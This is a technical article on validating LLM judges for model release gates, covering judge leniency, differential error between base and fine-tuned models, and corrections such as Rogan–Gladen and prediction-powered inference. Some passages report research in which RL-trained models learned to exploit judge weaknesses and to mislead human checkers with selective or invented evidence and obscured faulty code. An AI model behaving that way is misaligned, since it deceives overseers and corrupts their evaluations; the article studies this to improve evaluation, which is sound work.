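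A judge that passes most bad answers can hide most of a regression. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers are bad, and fine-tuning raises this to 20%. A judge with 96% sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and 25% specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects) passes 93.9% of the base model's answers and 91.8% of the fine-tuned model's, so the ten-point regression appears as a drop of about two points.

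A model that is good at writing answers isn't necessarily good at rejecting bad ones. According to the project page for AICET's study *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

The researchers combined the 14 judges in several ways and compared the resulting estimates of each model's quality with human labels. Majority voting reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. A minority veto, which rejects an answer if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, cut the largest error to 2.8%.

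A simple calculation shows why the veto works so much better than a majority vote. If each of the 14 judges independently rejects a quarter of bad answers, a majority will reject only about 1% of them, while at least four judges will reject about 48%. If each judge also wrongly rejects 4% of good answers, four or more will reject only about 0.2% of them. Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so the best number of vetoes to require depends on the judges and the task, and a team needs human labels to find it.

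The most accurate method was a regression that estimated each judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled answers and corrected for them. It cut the largest error to 1.2%, but the labels took about 200 hours of human work. The correction improves the estimate of a model's overall quality but does not show which individual answers are bad.

Leniency is most harmful when fine-tuning produces fluent but wrong answers. A support assistant trained on a few thousand conversations may learn how agents talk about refunds without learning the refund rules, and a lenient judge will pass most of its mistakes.

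### Panels and other general remedies

A panel of judges can cancel biases that point in different directions, but not biases that its members share, such as a preference for markdown. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude favoured the second answer and Llama the first. This panel resisted misleading wording better than panels of all the large models or all the small ones, but apologies in the answers and the order of the answers still affected its judgments.

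In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the mix of model families on a panel of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. The team should therefore fix the panel's membership before seeing any scores.

Asking a judge to reason before it decides has mixed results. In Soumik's tests, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points. The most effective method in those tests combined reasoning with a detailed rubric and ran each pair in both orders. It improved Claude by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.5, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to be sure of. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in Qwen models.

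*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for correcting several biases at once after the judge has answered. It uses human-labelled comparisons to find groups of answer pairs, such as those where the first answer is longer, for which the judge's confidence is too high or too low, and then adjusts that confidence. This reduced bias and made the judge more accurate on five benchmarks. The mathematical guarantee is strongest for biases that the team names in advance. For other biases, it depends on whether the data given to the method capture the pattern in the judge's errors.

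### Why the training judge can't be the gate

In reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer is often a judge model's score. If the same judge's scores also determine whether the trained model is released, the gate mostly tests whether training raised those scores, and it can't detect the judge's own mistakes.

Each score is the answer's real quality plus the judge's error, so training on the scores rewards both. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and vary by the same amount, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better, and the other point is judge error. A model trained on these scores learns to do whatever the judge overrates, such as adding emoji or leaving out "probably". The base model was not trained on them, so the judge overrates only the fine-tuned model.

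Li and colleagues found an average leakage score of 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini chose the preferred answers for DPO and then judged the resulting models. This figure is a rough guide to the size of the effect in a mild case, a single round of training on a fixed set of preferences. In reinforcement learning, the judge provides new scores throughout training, so the model has many more opportunities to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

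The release gate needs a judge from another model family that the team hasn't used for rewards, for labelling training data or for choosing between earlier candidates. Switching to a newer version from the same series doesn't make the judge independent, because related models share preferences, and neither does changing its instructions. People should also grade a sample of the answers, because judges from different families can share a bias.

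Even a separate judge loses its independence if the team keeps retraining until a candidate passes. The team learns a little from each failed attempt about what the judge scores highly, so after several attempts the team needs new test prompts and new human grades.

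## When the judge errs differently on the base and the fine-tuned model

A judge that makes the same mistakes on both models' answers makes the gap between the models look smaller, but the better model still scores higher. Fine-tuning can change how often the judge is wrong, which is called differential judge error, and the worse model can then get the higher score. A team can correct for this with human labels on the fine-tuned model's answers. Labels from the base model's answers are not a substitute, and using them can make the comparison worse than no correction.

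### How unequal errors reverse a result

Let t be the true pass rate, the share of a model's answers that are good. A judge with sensitivity s and specificity c passes a share s of the good answers and 1 − c of the bad ones, so it reports:

p = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

Since Youden's J is s + c − 1, this is the same as p = J × t + (1 − c). If s and c are equal for both models, the last term cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other:

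p_tuned − p_base = J × (t_tuned − t_base)

With s = 0.90 and c = 0.80, J is 0.70, so a true loss of 5 points appears as a loss of 3.5. The sign is right, but the loss is understated, which favours the candidate. A gate that allows a loss of up to 3 points on the judge's scale therefore allows a true loss of up to 4.3 points. To limit the true loss to 3 points, the gate would have to allow a loss of only 2.1 points on the judge's scale.

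Now suppose that fine-tuning makes the support assistant's prose more confident, and that the judge, like many, is more easily taken in by confident answers. The two models answer the same 400 prompts:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 320 (t = 0.80) | 300 (t = 0.75) |
| Good answers the judge passes | 288 (s = 0.90) | 285 (s = 0.95) |
| Bad answers | 80 | 100 |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 16 (c = 0.80) | 50 (c = 0.50) |
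| Judge's score | 304 (76.0%) | 335 (83.75%) |

A true loss of 5 points appears as a gain of nearly 8, and the model ships. Adding prompts to the test narrows the error bars but doesn't correct the estimate.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the judged difference into two parts:

judged difference = J_base × true difference + δ

δ = t_tuned × (s_tuned − s_base) + (1 − t_tuned) × (c_base − c_tuned)

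In the example, the shrunken true difference is −3.5 points and δ is +11.25, so the measured difference is +7.75. The sign reverses whenever δ has the opposite sign to the shrunken true difference and is larger in magnitude. A light fine-tune usually changes quality by only a few points, so δ doesn't have to be large to reverse the sign. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.90, a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.66 would have hidden the whole loss.

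The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it errs differently on the two models. In the example, the judge is right about 88% of the base model's answers and 84% of the fine-tuned model's, or 86% overall, which most teams would accept. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem in real data from a study of how follow-up prompts affect models' claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The automatic scorer had an F1 score (a common summary of accuracy) of 0.916, but the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

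Those rates are rough, with only 48 answers per prompt. The effect on a comparison was clearer. Over 300 matched cases, one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 points according to the reference rater. The reference rater was another language model, so the 2.3 isn't certain either. Epidemiologists have known since the 1950s that a medical test distorts comparisons between groups of patients in the same way if it errs more often in one group.

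### Two ways to correct the scores

Both of the usual corrections need a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled and the judge has scored.

The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from medical screening, where doctors wanted to know how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect test. It solves the equation for t:

t = (p + c − 1) / J

For the base model, this gives the correct value, (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 80%. For the fine-tuned model, using the judge's error rates on that model, it also gives the correct value, (0.8375 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45 = 75%.

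A team can also adjust the pass mark instead of the score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does with a limit on a model's failure rate. If the company requires 80% good answers, the base model needs a judged score of 76%, while the fine-tuned model needs 86% because the judge passes a much larger share of its bad answers.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use s and c. It takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

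t = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's label) on the calibration set

On a typical sample of the fine-tuned model's answers, people pass 75% and the judge passes 83.75%, so the correction is −8.75 points, compared with +4 points for the base model. Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI works as well for a scale from 0 to 4 as for pass and fail.

A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the judge counts:

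t = human average on labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate. If the judge is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In that case, Rogan–Gladen divides by a J close to zero, so its estimate can take almost any value.

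Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes/no labels no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, from applying their formulas to the worked example. It assumes 200 labelled answers per model and a very large number of answers that only the judge has scored.

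| Method | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| PPI | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Here, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the human labels alone, and this happens in other cases too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition under which the correction does better than a plain human evaluation with the same number of labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then the correction does better only for some pass rates. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, where it performs better.

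The methods differ much more when the judge is weak. In simulations by Chen and colleagues where the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On Chatbot Arena votes with about 10% of the comparisons labelled, the average 90% interval for a win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

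### Why the fine-tuned model needs its own labels

Human labels are expensive, and a team that has already labelled the base model's answers will want to use them again for each new candidate. In the worked example, that means correcting the fine-tuned model's 83.75% with the base model's error rates:

(0.8375 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 91.1%

The fine-tuned model now appears to be 11 points better than the base model, when it is really 5 points worse. The error in the difference between the models was about 13 points with the raw scores and is 16 with the "corrected" ones. Reusing the base model's PPI correction adds the same 4 points to both scores, so the false gain of 7.75 points doesn't change.

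For shared error rates to be valid, Lee and colleagues require the judge's behaviour to depend only on whether an answer is good, so that it passes good answers from both models at the same rate, and bad answers from both models at the same rate. The share of good answers may differ between the models. Suppose s = 0.90 and c = 0.80 for both models, but only 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers are good. The judge passes 62% of them, and the shared Rogan–Gladen correction returns the true 60%. The base model's PPI correction would give 66%, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of good and bad answers even when s and c don't change.

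This is an advantage of Rogan–Gladen when a judge's test data keep arriving in batches of varying difficulty. But the method is poorly suited to fine-tuning, because length and style are among the first things fine-tuning changes, and they can also influence a judge. Lee and colleagues note this influence, but their main analysis assumes that it doesn't change s and c between the two datasets.

In pairwise scoring, the judge's error rates can also change from one pair of models to another. Here t is the share of prompts on which people prefer the fine-tuned model's answer, and the judge has one sensitivity and one specificity for each pair. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's verdicts with human votes on Claude Opus 4 and three opponents. When people preferred the opponent, the judge agreed 74% of the time if the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44% of the time if it was Qwen3-235B.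 Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 comparisons, so part of that gap is chance, but a team has no good reason to assume that error rates measured on an earlier candidate apply to a new one.

### Shared and separate corrections, tested

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined how much bias shared calibration can introduce. When two models share error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. This also divides any mismatch δ in the judge's errors by J, so the bias is δ / J. In the worked example, the bias is 11.25 / 0.70, which gives the 16 points found above.

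Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. If the labels come from only one of the models, the λ that removes the bias under Lee and colleagues' assumption is 1/J, which turns the PPI++ formula into Rogan–Gladen. The judge shrinks the difference by a factor of J, so any method that relies on shared labels has to divide the measured difference by J, which also magnifies its errors.

#### The simulations

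Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, and a judge whose sensitivity equaled its specificity on each model. In one set of runs, the judge's overall quality varied while J stayed 0.05 higher for the second model. The shared correction's 95% intervals contained the truth too rarely even with a moderately good judge, and its bias grew as J fell. In the other set, J was fixed at 0.3 for the first model and varied for the second. When J was 0.6 for the second model, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. With separate PPI++ corrections, the intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time in both sets.

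These were friendly conditions for separate corrections, because the simulated data satisfied all of their assumptions.

#### Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5

In a test on real answers, Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The benchmark's answer key provided the ground truth. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

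The shared correction used labels only for Qwen, treating Qwen as a model already in use and Gemma as a new model without labels. A release team with old labels for its base model is in the same position. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Labelled answers | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
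|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | None | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | Qwen's | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | Both models' | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate | Both models', on half the calibration questions | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, separate | Both models', on all the calibration questions | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

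In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it well behind. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it was poor at catching either model's mistakes. The shared correction divided the raw difference by Qwen's J of 0.38, which widened it to −33.0 points and put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%. Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma's own family, also put Gemma behind, with a raw difference of −11.5 points that the shared correction widened to −21.8.

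Separate Rogan–Gladen estimates for the two models removed the confident mistake, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to inform a release decision. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size. The first PPI++ row used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, so the team could have got the right sign for the same money.

The published error rates suggest that the overshoot came from an unrepresentative calibration sample, though Fiedler treats it as a warning about poor judges. The rates are consistent with a calibration set of 239 biology questions on which Gemma got 193 right and Qwen got 163, a lead of 12.6 points. On the test questions, Gemma led by only 4.8 points. Because the judge was so weak, PPI++ relied mostly on the human-style labels, which happened to favor Gemma.

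In mathematics, the two models nearly tied, but the raw scores and the shared correction both showed a clear win for Qwen. PPI++ correctly showed almost no difference. In law, the raw scores from Mistral Large gave a lead of 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6, but only because the judge overrated both models by about the same amount. Establishing this required labels for both models.

#### Checking whether the error rates match

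Fiedler suggests measuring J separately on each model's answers and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, that is a strong reason not to use one correction for both models. A shared correction can still fail when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, ΔJ for Mistral Large was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02, and the shared correction produced a false result. As with the "no significant drop" rule, a small sample can miss a real difference.

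ΔJ can also be zero when the judge's errors on the two models are very different. Suppose s = 0.90 and c = 0.80 for the base model, and s = 0.80 and c = 0.90 for the fine-tuned model. J is 0.70 in both cases. If both models have a true pass rate of 80%, the judge gives the base model 76% and the fine-tuned model 66%, a false regression of ten points.

In a milder case from Fiedler's engineering results, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the judge, Mistral Large, caught 79.6% of Qwen's wrong answers and only 63.7% of Gemma's. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but it appeared as 9.3 in the raw scores and 20.8 after the shared correction. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately and use ΔJ only as a summary.

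### Evidence from new versions and fine-tuned models

Gemma and Qwen come from different companies and write differently. A base model and its fine-tuned version have much more in common, so a judge's errors on them may also be more similar, but there is less evidence on this.

Li's study comes closest to a real release decision. It covers 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions, 12 of them upgrades of the underlying model, on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Running the software's tests showed whether each repair worked. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) saw only the task and the proposed repair.

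The judges' errors depended heavily on which agent had written the repair, with GPT-6 Sol passing between 2% of one agent's failed repairs and 69% of another's. On the same tasks, all three judges tended to pass more failed repairs from stronger agents. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the share of its failed repairs that a judge passed averaged 0.82. Unequal errors favoured the newer version by 6.8 points on average. The usual shrinkage offset part of this, so the raw comparison favoured the newer version by 2.8 points overall.

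The judges' raw scores led to a different decision from the tests in 11 of 60 comparisons. In eight, the scores showed a clear improvement but the tests did not, and in the other three the scores missed a clear improvement that the tests showed. For example, a change to the setup of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its true success rate by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini scored it as a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol as a gain of 9.6. No judge's scores showed a clear improvement where the tests showed a clear decline.

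Correcting the new version's scores with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5, and the error grew in 59 of 60 comparisons. Some of this would happen even if the judge had the same error rates on both versions, because the correction divides by J, and the judges' typical J was only 0.19 to 0.38. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every random error. In simulations where the judge's error rates were the same on both versions, the correction multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

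Li found one confident reversal, on a test of customer-service agents. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The judge probably marked Claude down for calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy prohibited and Claude did in every conversation. The judge was arguably following its instructions, but the comparison was about the official success measure, which checked only whether the final database was right. Fine-tuning an assistant on a company's old conversations could easily give it a similar habit.

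Panels of judges had mixed results. In Li's customer-service test, combining the four judges gave the right decision in both areas. *GAUGE* (2026) also studied task-oriented agents. There, averaging four judges gave the wrong result on 27 of 87 close pairs, the same number as the best single judge, because the judges tended to fail on the same pairs.

#### Before and after fine-tuning

A few experiments compare a model with its fine-tuned version. In the safety tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the false alarms over one-letter replies were differential error, because only the fine-tuned models had learned to answer with a single letter.

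Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly measured how training a model changed its judges' error rates, but the judges were people. They trained models by reinforcement learning on rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. The models barely improved at either task, but people approved of their work more often.

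To keep the comparison fair, the researchers looked only at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. With a reward built for the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, so their specificity fell from 59% to 35%. For programs, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. During training, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that were harder to read.

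This is nearly the situation in the worked example, and it also creates a problem for the corrections in this section, which all assume the human labels are correct. If the people who label the calibration set are in a hurry, they may accept the same confident but wrong answers as the judge, and the correction will carry their mistakes into the result. To label refund answers accurately, they need the order record and enough time to check it.

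In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used rewards from judge models to train two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the model had mostly memorised which wrong answers earned a reward. That is a good argument for testing on new prompts, which removes most of this particular advantage.

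Some style still carried over from the judges. In all eight runs, students trained with judges that rewarded long answers also wrote long answers to new questions. Short factual answers leave little room for tone, so a support assistant could pick up more style from its judge than these models did.

None of these experiments uses careful human labels to measure a judge model's sensitivity and specificity on both a base model and an ordinary supervised fine-tune of it. The size of the problem in a typical support assistant is therefore unknown, though it might be small after a light fine-tune. A team can measure it for its own models by labelling answers from both.

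### Correcting the difference directly

A release gate needs the difference between the models more than it needs either score, and PPI++ can estimate that difference in one step. The team picks some of the test prompts at random and has people label both models' answers to them. On each labelled prompt, h is the fine-tuned model's human label minus the base model's, and j is the same difference in the judge's labels. The corrected difference is:

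D = average h + λ × (average j on the other prompts − average j on the labelled prompts)

With m labelled prompts and n others, all independent, its standard error is approximately:

SE = √[Var(h − λj) / m + λ² × Var(j) / n]

The gate then checks the lower bound, D − 1.645 × SE, against the margin. If the judge is more lenient on the fine-tuned model's outputs than on the base model's, the correction uses the labelled prompts to estimate that difference and, on average, removes it from the comparison.

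The judge may save fewer labels than the team hopes. With 80 labelled tasks in Li's coding data, the average 95% interval was 14.9 points wide using the test results alone and 14.2 with PPI++ added, which is about 5% narrower. Plain PPI widened it to 19.8. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ, and the judges' scores gave little information about those. It is therefore better to work out how many labels a gate needs before anyone relies on the judge.

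Choosing the prompts at random matters as much as the formula. If a team picks the hardest or most suspicious answers to label, it can learn how the judge fails, but the error rates won't describe the whole test. Crayton picked such answers in one audit to look for failures, and the scorer's F1 was 0.669, compared with 0.916 in a balanced sample. The labellers also shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, because their hopes for the new version could bias the labels.

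## What a judge must pass before its scores count

A judge's scores should count towards a release only after the team has measured and corrected for the judge's errors on answers from both models being compared. Many teams instead rely on raw scores after finding high agreement between the judge and people on a small sample. Simulations from September 2026 show that raw scores can produce false differences between equally good models, and on some scales this happens most often when agreement is high.

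### Why high agreement is not enough

Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference to find, using judges with various biases and amounts of random error. A standard significance test should report a difference in 5% of such comparisons, but on the judges' raw scores the rate was often far higher. For graded scales, false positives peaked when the judge's agreement with people was between about 0.80 and 0.90, whether measured by weighted kappa or by intraclass correlation. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one case the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

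These rates depend on the biases Arawjo built in, some of them severe, so they aren't estimates for a typical judge. The underlying problem is general, though. Agreement reflects all of a judge's errors, while a false difference comes only from errors that lean towards one model. Suppose half of each model's answers are good and the judge scores 100 answers from each:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
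|---|---|---|
| Good answers the judge fails | 5 | 2 |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 5 | 7 |
| Answers the judge passes | 50 | 55 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 91% |

Kappa over all 200 answers is 0.81, but the judge's scores show a five-point gain that doesn't exist. This happens because its mistakes on the base model cancel out, while those on the fine-tuned model mostly raise its score.

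On a graded scale, a more precise judge can be more misleading. Suppose the two models are equally good, but the judge adds 0.2 points to every answer from the fine-tuned model. If its scores also contain enough random error that their correlation with people's scores is about 0.7, a test on 100 prompts finds a false difference about 27% of the time. With much less random error, the correlation rises to about 0.95, but the 0.2 points are easier to detect, so the false-positive rate rises to about 86%. Both figures assume that people's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that the difference between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5. The risk disappears only when agreement is so close to perfect that it rules out a bias toward either model.

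Arawjo also found a false difference in real data. A panel of six judge models scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel had substantial agreement with trained raters (weighted kappa 0.66). The panel's raw scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed none (p = 0.47). The panel overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those on another. After a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of 30 labels per topic, and 5% of them gave a false positive, which is the expected rate.

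A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, Arawjo compared an assistant's usual feedback with a plainer, shorter version whose true score was 1.5 points higher out of 25. Because of the judge's bias towards longer feedback, the plain version scored 0.08 points lower, even though the judge's intraclass correlation with the human labels was 0.83. With only 15 labelled items per version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points.

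### The validation procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a mistake in an early step can spoil all the labels collected later.

1. Define the property the judge will score.
2. Check that people agree on it.
3. Tune the judge on separate data.
4. Draw a random sample of prompts and take both models' answers to each.
5. Have people label the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
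6. Estimate the judge's error rates for each model and each important slice.
7. Correct the comparison.
8. Fix the judge's version.

A definition should be narrow enough for two people to apply it the same way. For the support assistant, "the reply promises nothing the company can't confirm" is easier to apply than "the reply is trustworthy". It also helps to write down borderline cases, such as whether "you should get your refund soon" counts as a promise.

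Two or more people then label the same answers independently. Arawjo advises using a judge only for properties on which people would agree with a kappa of at least 0.61. If their agreement is lower, the team can rewrite the property's definition or have people label everything. Correcting a judge with disputed labels only makes its scores match one side of the dispute.

Tuning includes any change to the judge's prompt, rubric or settings, and Arawjo counts even informal adjustments, such as reading a few disagreements and rewording a line of the prompt. During tuning, before spending money on labels, the team can also run the basic checks that Norman and colleagues recommend, such as swapping the order of the answers. Data used for tuning cannot be used again to measure the judge's errors, because the judge will do unusually well on those answers and the correction will underestimate its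 errors elsewhere. Automatic tuning carries the same risk. RAND found that tools for optimising a grader's prompt often overfitted to synthetic validation data, and that a single rubric worked better than more complicated methods.

The final sample, required for the paired correction, is a random draw of prompts with both models' answers to each. The team removes the model names, shuffles the answers and hides the judge's verdicts from the labellers. Blinding is incomplete if labellers can tell the models apart by style, for example because one uses far more exclamation marks.

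The error rates for each model show where the judge goes wrong, but they are often too imprecise to show that it is equally accurate on both models. Suppose 200 labelled answers from the base model include 40 bad ones, and 200 from the fine-tuned model include 50. If the judge's specificity falls from 0.80 on the base model to 0.66 on the fine-tuned model, the difference will be statistically significant only about a third of the time. In the earlier worked example, a fall of that size was enough to hide a five-point loss. The team should therefore correct the comparison for the judge's errors whether or not the error rates differ significantly. Arawjo also treats correction as mandatory, however good the agreement looks.

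Labels are even scarcer within a single slice of the prompts. If 5% of prompts are in Polish, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them, and perhaps two bad answers from each model. A team that cares about Polish-speaking customers needs an extra random sample of Polish prompts, and has to weight the Polish prompts back down to 5% when it calculates the overall result.

The correction can apply PPI++ to the difference between the models, as the previous section described. The team also records the judge's exact model version, prompt, rubric and settings, and keeps the judge's full output for every answer. Without these records, nobody can tell later whether a score changed because of the assistant or the judge.

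### How many labels a gate needs

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, which here means each model, and sets 15 as an absolute minimum. The value of the judge's extra scores depends on how closely they follow people's. This formula, which Arawjo takes from earlier work on PPI, expresses it as an effective number of human labels:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − r² (1 − N_lab / N))

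N_lab is the number of items with human labels, N is the number of items the judge has scored, including the labeled ones, and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With 100 labels, 1,000 scored items and r² = 0.6, the result is 100 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or about 217. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 217 human labels alone.

| r² | 100 labels, 1,000 scored items | 100 labels, unlimited scored items |
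|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 156 | 167 |
| 0.6 | 217 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 357 | 500 |

Scoring more items with the judge soon stops helping because its errors limit how much each score can add. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if r² is below about 0.2. In the simulations, these values corresponded to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43.

Real judges can miss the r² target of 0.4. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. The models' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so r² was between 0.22 and 0.31. The human scores may be part of the problem. In four sets of English essays, the correlation between two trained raters was as low as 0.62, which is an r² of only 0.38.

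For a paired release test, r must be the correlation between the human and judge *differences* used in the paired correction. Each difference is the fine-tuned model's label minus the base model's on the same prompt. This correlation can be much lower than the one between ordinary scores. A judge may easily distinguish a hard billing question from an easy one, which raises the ordinary correlation, but struggle to distinguish two similar answers to the same question. In the coding-agent comparisons from the previous section, the judges' scores narrowed the interval by only about 5%, which implies an r² of about 0.14 by this formula.

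The formula also shows how many labelled prompts a small margin requires. With 10% disagreement between the models and a 2-point margin, a test without a judge needs about 1,550. If a judge scores 10,000 prompts and r² for the differences is 0.6, about 680 labelled prompts give the same precision. At two minutes per answer, with two answers per prompt, labelling then takes about 45 hours instead of just over 100. If r² is only 0.14, the team must label about 1,360 prompts, so the judge saves very little labelling.

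Thirty labels per model are enough to start correcting a judge but rarely enough to pass a gate. With 30 labelled prompts, 300 scored by the judge and an r² of 0.4, the effective number of labels is 47. If the models disagree on 10% of prompts and are equally good, the lower confidence bound on their difference will typically be around −7.6 points, which fails any reasonable margin.

#### Rare safety failures

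Thirty labels are especially inadequate for rare safety failures. If a model gives real help in 1% of its answers to harmful requests, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 30 contains no failures. If it contains none, the team can't estimate how many failures the judge misses, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 10%.

Perfect agreement on a small sample is also a problem, because if the judge and the labellers agree on all 30 answers, PPI adds no uncertainty for the judge's errors. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial labelled items for each model, one where the judge is too lenient and one where it is too strict, and reporting that they were added. The correction then allows for some judge error, but the artificial items provide no information about failures that nobody has seen.

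A team can find more failures with the same number of labels by sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately. Suppose the judge scores 5,000 answers to harmful requests and flags 100. People label all 100 and confirm 40 failures. They also label a random 300 of the 4,900 unflagged answers and find no failures. Up to about 1% of the unflagged answers, or 49, could still be failures by the rule of three. The overall failure rate is therefore between 0.8% and about 1.8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers, so the next labels should go there.

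The team has to do this for both models and, in any average, weight each labelled answer by the number of answers it represents. Pooling the 400 labels without these weights would give a failure rate of 10%, because people looked at every flagged answer but few of the others.

### What official guidance recommends

Official bodies recommend checking judges against people, but their advice is much less specific than Arawjo's. The US standards institute NIST published AI 800-2, an initial draft on testing language models automatically, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices are voluntary and cover choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December.

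In its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft. The guidance suggests checking judges on a representative sample, using several judges or rubrics, calculating their agreement and applying techniques such as PPI. It also says evaluators should log the judge's work as well as the tested model's, along with the model version, provider and settings.

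The Network also recommends keeping the data used to refine a test separate from the data used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. This advice is about getting the best performance from the model being tested, but it applies equally well to a judge's prompt. A release team would probably want to reverse the proportions, because its final sample has to be large enough to support a narrow margin.

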